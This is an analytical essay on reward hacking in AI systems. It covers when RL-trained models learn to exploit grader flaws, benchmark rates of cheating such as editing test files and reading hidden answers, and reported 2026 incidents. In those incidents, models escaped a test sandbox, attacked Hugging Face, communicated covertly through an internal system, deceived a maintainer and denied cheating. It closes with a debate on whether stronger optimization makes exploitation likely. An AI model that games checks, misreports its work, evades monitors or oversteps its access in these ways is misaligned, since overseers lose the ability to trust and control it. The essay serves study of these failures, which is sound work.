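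More rollouts per problem tended to make onset earlier, presumably because a rare exploit is more likely to appear in a larger sample. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, also had a marked effect, as did the order of the problems. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come last, when few correct solutions are available to compete with cheating. That would be the same effect that made exploits spread only on hard mathematics problems.

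Chance also plays a large part. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more, they were off by 24% on average. Their predictions were more accurate with SimHack, a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct, cheating or other answer on every problem and learns from real runs how rewards for one problem change behaviour on the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they were off by 11% on average when predicting the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model.

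They then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, cheating began 97% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This suggests that developers can delay cheating considerably without fixing the flaw. To fit the simulator, however, researchers need real training runs on the same set of problems and must be able to recognize the cheating.

These results don't necessarily contradict the success of exposure, because the two studies compare different things. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run. The boast and the empty proof had the same learning rate, problems and number of rollouts, so none of these could favour one exploit over the other. Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in those conditions. The starting rate of cheating is also only part of exposure, which includes the number of rollouts and the grader's acceptance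 rate.

The mathematics runs showed signs of the same limits. An exposure high enough to produce exploitation on hard problems produced none on easy ones. Predictions of timing were also much less precise than predictions of order, even with fixed settings. For one of the boast runs, the predicted onset was step 82, with a 90% range from step 44 to step 153. All six onsets in that group of runs fell within their ranges, but each came about a third earlier than predicted. A developer can therefore use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first, but not to predict precisely when exploitation will begin.

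### Training and fuzzing as searches

A fuzzer and a training run must both first produce an input that triggers a flaw. A fuzzer needs to do this only once because it saves the input, but training keeps no such record. Each reward slightly changes the policy's probabilities, and a pattern that earns too few rewards can gradually disappear. In the mathematics runs, seeded patterns became rarer unless the grader accepted them.

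This greatly affects which flaws count as findable. An exposure of 1.92 in 256 rollouts is one rewarded exploit in every 133, and models learned no exploit rarer than that in the main runs. A search that only had to record a flaw once could find one that appeared in just one of a run's 76,800 rollouts, which is almost 600 times rarer. The ratio applies only to these runs, but it shows how a training run can come across a flaw without learning to exploit it.

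The two searches also start from different places. Fuzzers work from random characters or altered sample files, so they often produce inputs that no person would write. A language model starts by imitating text that people have written, and most of its rollouts are attempts at the task. It is more likely to find a flaw close to an ordinary attempt, such as an opener with nothing after it or a program that returns the example answers. It would rarely produce the bizarre inputs that crash a text editor, at least until training had changed it a lot. The gibberish that Huang and colleagues observed came late in training.

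Ray's experiments with fuzzed graders show why it matters which answers a search starts with. A search that kept and varied its highest-scoring answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with the buggy mathematics grader, but a stricter grader judged only 15% of its answers correct. The pool of templates already contained the exploits, so the search was likely to try them from the beginning. An actual policy might produce the same answers only once in ten thousand rollouts. Lyu and colleagues point out that fuzzing a grader measures which answers it accepts, but not how often a policy will produce them.

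Developers can measure the missing rate by sampling the policy before training. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its exposure in a step of 256 rollouts is at most 0.19, with 95% confidence, however often the grader would accept it. This limit, like the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, holds only while the samples come from the same distribution, and training changes the policy at every step. A coverage-guided fuzzer also gets more help in reaching a rare flaw than a policy trained with a pass/fail grader, which gives no reward for an answer that comes close to exploiting the flaw.

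Training also tends to concentrate on one exploit at a time, whereas a fuzzer can keep recording new failures. The 12 main runs with exploitation produced only 14 onsets in total, because the first successful exploit usually kept others from taking hold. The cheating that developers see in a training run is therefore an incomplete guide to the grader's flaws. In two of the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern, it was the one that had originally taken hold first. A different exploit replaced it, and the onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

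## What makes a trained system use a flaw it can find

A trained system can come to use a flaw in two ways. Training may have rewarded that kind of cheating so often that it became a habit. Or a capable model may find the flaw during a task and improvise, even though it never encountered that flaw in training. Developers can check their training logs for signs of a habit, but clean logs don't rule out improvisation.

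### Habit and improvisation

A habit learned in training, such as the policy's habit of answering nearly every mathematics problem with a boast, can spread beyond the tasks that produced it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks in which cheating would do varying amounts of harm. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor, it also cheated successfully much more often on tasks outside that group. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

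Models can also improvise without such a history. Many opened the folder of solutions in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which didn't exist until after their training had ended. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers on the internet and decoded them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used past cases to build a tool that audits benchmarks for flaws. They write that cheating emerges spontaneously in leading models, without overfitting to the test.

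Suppose a developer checks all 76,800 rollouts of a training run and finds no cheating. The developer can then be 95% confident that the policies that produced those rollouts had a cheating rate below about one in 25,600 attempts. But that limit applies only to the tasks and safeguards used in training, so it doesn't cover a writable test file that the model first encounters on a customer's computer.

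Habit and improvisation can also overlap. A model that earned rewards in thousands of tasks by getting around obstacles may try to get around a new safeguard too, even though that safeguard never appeared in its training. Outsiders rarely see a company's training logs, so they usually can't tell how much of a particular case was habit.

### When breaking a rule pays

Developers can penalize cheating, but a penalty doesn't always make cheating unprofitable. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that a reward can teach a rule only as a price. "Do not edit the tests" becomes "editing the tests costs points", and training charges those points only when something notices the edit. Breaking the rule therefore pays when the expected reward, after penalties, exceeds the expected reward for keeping it:

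B − d × c > K

Here B is the expected reward for breaking the rule, not counting any penalty; d is the chance that the developers' checks detect the violation; c is the penalty; and K is the expected reward for keeping the rule.

For example, suppose the coding model with the editable test file passes 30% of the time on some set of problems when it attempts them honestly, so K is 0.3. Editing the file always passes, so B is 1. A monitor detects 40% of edits and deducts 1 point for each one it detects, which cancels the reward. An edit then earns 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 on average, twice as much as an honest attempt.

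The developers could remove the incentive to edit by detecting more than 70% of edits or by raising the penalty above 1.75 points. They could also keep the monitor unchanged and give the model easier problems. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, K would be 0.9 and the model would no longer have an incentive to edit.

Another option is to reward honest failure. This lowers what Baum and colleagues call goal pressure, which is how strongly training rewards finishing a task compared with truthfully reporting that it can't be done. Suppose the model earns half a point whenever it fails and admits it. Honest work is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, slightly more than the 0.6 for editing. Baum and colleagues expect lower goal pressure to make violations rarer but never impossible. For rules that no gain should override, they recommend removing the ability to break them, which here means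 taking away permission to edit the file.

The condition also covers rule-breaking that nobody notices. In Baum and colleagues' example, an AI agent negotiates a deal by email and must keep the messages it handles private. The talks stall, and the agent could close the deal by forwarding a private message. If training doesn't detect the leak, an agent that leaks only when it won't be noticed earns the reward for the deal, while one that never leaks earns nothing. When leaks would be detected, both agents keep the messages private and earn the same reward. So training sometimes favours the agent that leaks when it won't be noticed, and never favours the agent that always keeps the rule.

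This is a claim about what training favours, and Baum and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't predict which policy a given run will produce. Training can't reinforce an edit that would raise the reward if the policy never tries it. A finished model usually receives no reward, so it acts on the tendencies training left it with. It may cheat when cheating no longer brings any benefit, or behave honestly even when cheating would help it.

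*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* also assumes that an agent chooses by weighing benefits against drawbacks. An earlier paper in the same line, *Norms at a Price* (2026), goes further, holding that compliance lasts only as long as it is the option with the highest return. Some of the behaviour measured in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents acting on behalf of patients over long tasks, doesn't fit this account. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, those that broke a permission rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. When the same model attempted the same task both ways, the rule-breaking run was shorter in only a third of 75 pairs. Agents also often broke rules they had read. They seem to have overlooked or misapplied them, which weighing benefits against drawbacks can't explain.

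*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted the written specification and told them not to modify the test file. Five models cheated in 88% of episodes overall. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. With one added sentence stating which instruction had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

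Some of that cheating may have come from a wrong guess about what the user wanted, but the models' reasoning suggests that not all of it did. One model that had edited the test file explained that the ban "might be a standard instruction" for the normal case, and that this was a special case. Clearer instructions stopped the cheating, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench.

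### How often models take a shortcut

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models office-style tasks, such as searching a log or building a small machine-learning pipeline, that had tempting shortcuts. The prompt didn't mention cheating or monitoring. One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two steps.

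The models' cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, and its rate was lower than R1-Zero's in all four families of tasks.

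That is good evidence that later training can make a large difference to cheating, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. As Thaman points out, the two models differ in all the training that followed their initial training. V3 was trained on examples that may have taught it good habits, and R1-Zero was not.

In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut. R1-Zero, for instance, read the checking script, invented the results of a machine-learning pipeline, and described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, as the incentive condition would suggest, because honest work succeeds less often there. Simple repairs, such as removing the grader's files from the model's reach, cut cheating by 5.7 percentage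 points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved just as many tasks as before.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests when models exploit flaws planted in text games such as Wordle. Its game benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, automatically records when a model uses a planted flaw, as does Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench. In one experiment, three models played Wordle in series of ten games and could remember earlier games in the series. The answer to each game was in a hidden file. The models often played several games, and lost some, before they found and used the file. After that, they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

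Roth and colleagues call cheating "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model remembered where the file was. Its parameters didn't change between games, so no habit could have formed through training. Within a single series, these three models needed time to discover the flaw but could exploit it again almost immediately.

The full benchmark covers 21 games and 12 models. Each model played series of three games, and on average the models used at least one planted flaw in 17.2% of series. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average (8.5%) and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest (28.5%). Rates also differed widely between flaws, so whether a model uses one flaw is a poor guide to whether it will use another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of series but tried to alter the opponent's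 input in only 5.7%.

In a separate experiment with five models, cheating generally increased as the games became harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't stop it. Telling a model it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when threatened this way.

### Copying another agent's shortcut

Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, so a model can also learn about a flaw by seeing another agent use it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, produced two models that cheated on programming tests in different ways. They gave each one documents about how the tests worked and trained it by reinforcement learning. They then showed other models three, five or ten programs that a cheating model had written and the flawed tests had accepted. These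 programs solved different problems from the ones the new models faced, so the new models could reuse the trick but not the answers.

The table shows the share of the new models' programs that used a known cheat to pass. The figures are for the one of the two cheating models whose cheating spread more.

| Model that saw the programs | 3 programs | 5 programs | 10 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
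| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Programs from comparison models trained with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning led to almost no cheating. The kind of cheat also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the other model's cheat in at most 19% of its programs. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cheat copied more often looked like ordinary supporting code, while the other had no obvious connection with the task.

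A model may fail to copy a cheat because it doesn't understand the cheat or because it won't use it. Hu and colleagues think both happened. Several small models copied almost no cheats, possibly because they lacked the skill, but GPT-5.5, a strong programmer, copied them just as rarely.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which they had less reason to think the rules allowed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

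The effect also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This difference came from what the agents had seen while working, not from further training, so a log that covers only a model's own training would miss it.

### The incidents of 2026

Several models have gone well beyond copying answers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't yet released could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, the models spent much of their effort on escaping the isolated test environment instead of solving the problems. They escaped, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the solutions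 to the test.

Training is very unlikely to have rewarded a break-in at Hugging Face, so habit can explain at most a general readiness to look for ways round an obstacle. The set-up also encouraged such behaviour, because OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks and the test itself called for attacks. Unlike the human attackers in the software incidents, who had their own motives, the models were pursuing a goal the developers had set, though nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target.

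The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that summer. In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests. The institute published its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment of the incident, also from October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

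The model may have attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. The institute checked this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, but this doesn't completely rule out the explanation, since the model may not have believed what it was told. When the testers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It could evidently recognize the harm, but this didn't reliably affect what it did during the task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, and they also said more often that they were being tested.

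Incidents like these prove that capable models can exploit flaws nobody had pointed out to them, but they don't show how often models do so. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the same point about the evaluation group METR's earlier report of cheating by models. They treat METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of prevalence.

In July 2026, the institute also measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on cybersecurity tasks with clear limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model kept looking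 for a way through until it reached an outside internet service and set off an alarm. The model could not succeed honestly, so K in the incentive condition is zero, although nobody can know whether the model reasoned in those terms.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found higher rates on similar tasks. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Explicit warnings and a list of forbidden actions lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after the warnings than before. Much of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the test's infrastructure.

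### The December 2026 figures

In early December, several outlets reported that cheating had become much rarer in the newest models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wrote that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The numbers come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched that week. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

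Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and overstepping a limit. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the scenarios.

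| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The gap between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance, but the differences near the top mean little. For example, a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one-fifth of its runs on a single scenario and never on the other 24. The headlines also compare companies with their rivals, which doesn't show that each company's models have improved. Google's results suggest some improvement, since both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the models may differ in size and purpose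 as well as age.

### Why the rates are lower

Every model faces the same scenarios on Gray Swan's benchmark, so one model can't score better than another because it met fewer flaws there. Fewer flaws in training could still contribute, because a company that repairs its training graders gives its models fewer chances to learn to exploit flaws. Repairing the environment a model works in also directly lowers the rate of exploitation, as it did in Thaman's tests, without making the model more honest.

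A strong model may also have less need to cheat. If GPT-6.2 Astra can complete nearly all 25 scenarios honestly, a low score shows how it behaves when honest work succeeds. Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest it would cheat more often when honest work fails. Gray Swan could check this by adding scenarios that the best models usually fail.

Awareness of testing is harder to rule out. OpenAI's safety report, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that Astra showed more signs than before of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but a model can still recognize that an unfamiliar scenario is a test.

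Baum and colleagues conclude that no behavioural test can show that a model would follow a rule unobserved, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be alone may have recognized the test. They are right that such tests can't prove this, but testers can still learn something by varying how much a scenario looks like a test and checking whether the cheating rate changes. If it doesn't, awareness of the test becomes a less likely explanation for the model's behaviour, at least in that scenario. Noticing a test also won't necessarily make a model behave better.

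The remaining explanation is that the newer models are less inclined to use a flaw even when they know about it and could gain from it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) offers modest support. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they showed every model the cheat. Claude Opus 5 copied it far less often than Claude Opus 4.7, and lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

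Even a real tendency to cheat may appear only in some settings. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheats that Hu and colleagues showed it, yet it tried to cheat in 11.4% of its runs in the UK institute's cybersecurity test. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cheating rate of the 12 models in Hack-Verifiable TextArena but the highest rate of the five that the institute tested. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated less than any of the three OpenAI models in the institute's test, but it copied a colleague's cheat in up to 85% of its programs.

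## Does stronger optimization close the gap?

Recent models cheat in anywhere from under 1% to more than 60% of runs, so a model that can exploit a flaw won't necessarily do so. Some researchers expect this gap to close as optimization gets stronger, because a powerful enough search for high scores will end up exploiting errors in the scoring. Others expect stronger models to exploit flaws in their safeguards less often, partly because they will better understand what their developers wanted.

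### How selection magnifies small errors

*Optimization Amplifies* (2018), by MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, argues for the first view with a simple mathematical example. It starts with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 times, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4, so selection alone can make a very rare event nearly certain.

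His second example concerns small errors in the target. Suppose someone draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. Numbers near 1 can be up to 0.501 away, while numbers near 0 can be at most 0.499 away, so any number above 0.998 beats every number at the bottom end. If the sample contains no number above 0.998, the winner is equally likely to come from either end. The winner of n draws therefore comes from the top end with probability 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ, which is 51% for ten draws, 93% for 1,000 and practically 100% for a million. Changing the target to 0.501 gives the advantage to the bottom end. This makes almost no difference with ten draws, but with a million it almost always moves the winner from one end of the range to the other.

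If a grader has a small flaw, a weak search may still produce the same honest answers as it would with a perfect grader, but a strong search may produce answers that depend entirely on the flaw. Garrabrant stresses that this happens under any optimization, with or without an adversary. His argument therefore supports Soares's advice to design for intelligent searches even if no AI system ever turns hostile.

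The arithmetic applies most directly to a system that samples many answers and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose a coding model edits its test file in one attempt in 1,000. If the system samples 5,000 attempts, the chance that the model edits the file at least once is 99.3%. If it does, and no honest attempt passes, the system will submit an attempt in which the model edited the file.

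The result is very different if 30% of attempts pass honestly. A pass/fail grader gives honest and cheating passes the same score, so the system chooses at random among about 1,500 honest passes and five cheating ones, and submits a cheat about 0.3% of the time. Selection greatly increases cheating only when cheating scores higher than the available honest answers, which is also why exploits spread on hard mathematics problems and not on easy ones.

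A stronger search also can't find something that doesn't exist. Garrabrant opens with a puzzle about numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in several bases at once. The smallest such number above 1 for bases 2 through 5 is 82,000. Nobody has found one that also works in base 6, and probably none exists. One reader objected that this example undermines Garrabrant's point, because even a superintelligence can't find a number that doesn't exist. The objection is fair, and it applies to safeguards too. Removing a flaw protects against a search of any strength, although other flaws may remain.

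### One usable flaw among many

An AI system may need to use only one flaw to do harm, so exploitation can be likely overall even if it is unlikely for any particular flaw. Suppose a system's safeguards have 1,000 flaws, and the system finds each one with probability 0.01 and uses a flaw it has found with probability 0.1. The chance that it finds and uses any given flaw is then 0.001. If the flaws are independent, the chance that it uses at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

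That figure depends heavily on independence. A single disposition might instead govern whether the system uses any of the flaws, with a 10% chance that training produced a system that uses every flaw it finds and a 90% chance that it produced one that uses none. The total would then never exceed 10%, however many flaws there are. In an intermediate case, the flaws fall into ten kinds of 100 flaws each, with a separate disposition for each kind.

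The table shows the chance that the system uses at least one flaw.

| Dispositions | Finds 1% of flaws | Finds 10% of flaws | Finds every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each flaw | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One for each of ten kinds | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| One for all flaws | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A stronger search moves the system to the right in the table. In the top row, exploitation soon becomes almost certain, but in the bottom row the change makes almost no difference, because the search was already almost certain to find at least one of the 1,000 flaws.

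A shared disposition isn't necessarily safer, because it would make incidents rarer but worse. In the first column, the system uses one flaw on average in every row. With separate dispositions, it will usually use none, one or two. With a shared disposition, it uses none in nine cases out of ten and about ten in the remaining case.

The cap of 10% also assumes that a system either has the disposition or lacks it. A probability of 0.1 could instead mean that every system cheats at a tenth of its opportunities. Repeated exposure to even a single flaw would then be dangerous, because the chance of at least one cheat reaches 88% after 20 independent opportunities.

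Evidence is mixed on whether real models have shared dispositions. In the Wordle experiment by Roth and colleagues, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again, but this may be because they could remember where the hidden file was. A model's use of one kind of flaw was a poor predictor of its use of another, which is closer to the middle row of the table.

Training can make a tendency to exploit flaws more common. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games" with planted loopholes, in which models learned exploits that carried over to new tasks. Findings differ on whether learning to cheat also leads to other misconduct. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its real coding environments also committed sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious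 Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without becoming severely misaligned.

If the same disposition leads a model to exploit different flaws, developers may be able to change it without knowing every flaw. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when it shouldn't. According to MIRI, this has worked better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which models that had learned to cheat stopped misbehaving in casual chats but still misbehaved in more complex tasks. But researchers don't fully understand why inoculation prompting works, and it has known gaps.

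### Training without an opponent

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks AI developers need the habits of mind of a good security engineer. Quintin Pope (2023) disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that machine learning has little in common with computer security. For example, swapping two nearby layers of a language model barely affects its performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin the protocol. This shows that models tolerate arbitrary changes surprisingly well, but Garrabrant is concerned with changes that a search selects because they score highly, and the example is weak evidence about those.

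Pope mainly argues that alignment usually has no opponent. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time doesn't face this problem, since the training algorithm won't adapt to defeat the method. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

Pope suggests dealing with the remaining 1% by, for example, training several models and having them check one another. If three models each fail 1% of the time, independently, two or more will fail together only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three learned from the same flawed grader, they may well fail together, and comparing them will reveal little. Pope's remedy therefore assumes independence between the models' failures, as the argument from numbers does between flaws.

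Pope also distinguishes between having a weakness and seeking it out. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly, but most people try to avoid them, and Pope doesn't think the mere possibility makes people immoral. He judges an AI system the same way, by whether it moves towards or away from inputs that would break its values. He accepts that such flaws exist but disputes that AI systems will exploit them. He wrote that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself", and in 2023 the people searching for ways round its safeguards were its users.

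In the comments under his post, Pope gives a reason to expect less cheating from better models. Developers can't specify everything they want, so a model has to generalize from limited examples. Pope says pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, gives models expectations about how to do this properly. He cites an experiment with RoBERTa, an early language model. With little pretraining, it learned shortcuts that happened to fit its later training examples, but with more it tended to learn the linguistic rule those examples were meant to teach.

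Some of the evidence from reinforcement learning fits this. The unseeded mathematics policy almost never wrote the worthless answers that its grader would have accepted. EleutherAI's models were slow to start cheating unless prompted, even when the researchers tried several attempts per task and different mixtures of exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, but it did rise, so a much longer run might have ended differently.

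Knowing what developers want also doesn't ensure that a model will do it. In a 2025 METR test whose results MIRI reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. This result isn't typical, since clearer instructions have worked well with other models, but it shows that they don't always work.

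Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a related case in a 2019 discussion on the online forum LessWrong. He agreed that developers would need strong security against a powerful system that was searching for ways to defeat them, but he thought they could avoid building such a system. His first choice was to make AI systems that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, developers could limit the systems' power or not build them at all. He thought trying to contain a much more capable adversary should be the last resort.

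Shah also doubted that useful AI systems would pursue one simple goal to extremes. A system that did so would keep breaking common-sense rules and would fail long before it reached human-level intelligence. A successful system would have to learn those rules and would probably remain somewhat uncertain about its goal. Since extreme states are good for only a few possible goals, an uncertain system would tend to avoid them.

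For example, suppose a system is choosing between two actions and considers three readings of its instructions equally likely. An ordinary action scores 0.7 under every reading. An extreme action scores 1 under one reading and 0 under the other two, so its expected score is about 0.33. The system should choose the extreme action only if it is more than 70% sure of the reading under which that action scores 1.

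This is a good reason for caution in a system that considers several readings before it acts. It helps much less during training, when a grader applies the same rule to every attempt. An answer that exploits the rule gets the full reward, even if it would score badly under another reading. Repeated rewards could therefore teach a model to ignore its uncertainty.

### How an opponent could arise anyway

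A commenter under Pope's post agreed that the training process isn't "thinking back" at its designers, but said the AI system it produces might be. The commenter described training as a search for a program that scores well on a particular set of data under a particular scoring rule, and argued that the data and the rule mostly determine whether that program is an adversary. The commenter thought most choices of data and rule would produce a misaligned system, so developers need a security engineer's caution when deciding what to train on.

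Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary and that security thinking would then be appropriate. The two sides still disagree about how easily developers can choose data and scoring rules that avoid producing such a system. Neither the record of fuzzing nor the behaviour of the training algorithm settles this, because both sides accept that the algorithm is neutral.

A similar reply to Shah on MIRI's behalf said that MIRI also wants to avoid building an adversary, but considers this the hard part. According to the reply, the problem is that large amounts of search find loopholes and produce strange, extreme situations, even if nothing hostile is involved. Developers might also end up with far more optimization than they intended, so MIRI wanted methods that would still work if that happened.

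Shah thought such methods would be better if they required no extra time or resources, but he expected them to take much longer to develop. He hoped smaller failures would come first and reveal dangers that developers had overlooked. He assumed that capabilities would grow gradually and said he would be much less hopeful if they jumped suddenly.

Pope's critics have a strong example from 2026. MIRI reports that OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

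Pope's description of ChatGPT in 2023 doesn't fit these models, which adapted to a repair much as human attackers adapt to a new defence. The case also weakens Shah's hope, because the crash was an early warning and the response to it didn't prevent the attack. But neither man claimed such a system was impossible, and one company's training run can't show how many ways of training would produce one.

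Adaptation doesn't require a plan, either. Some of the models MIRI describes reason explicitly about finding another route after developers block the first. But the small mathematics policy that Lyu and colleagues trained could replace a blocked exploit without understanding the block. When the first pattern stopped earning rewards, training strengthened the next pattern that earned them. A safeguard that works 99% of the time can therefore lose its value without any intelligence working against it, if exploiting the remaining 1% of cases earns more reward.

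### Two meanings of stronger

People who expect stronger optimization to close the gap may mean more samples from the same search, such as a fuzzer on more machines or a training run with more rollouts. Or they may mean a search that reasons about its target, such as a model that reads a program's code and works out where the program fails.

More samples strengthen the claim that the search will discover a flaw. They help most with flaws the search was already fairly likely to reach, since each additional new flaw tends to require multiplying the computing power. More samples can't create a flaw in a fixed safeguard, so they don't affect whether one exists, although a new failing input may prove that one does.

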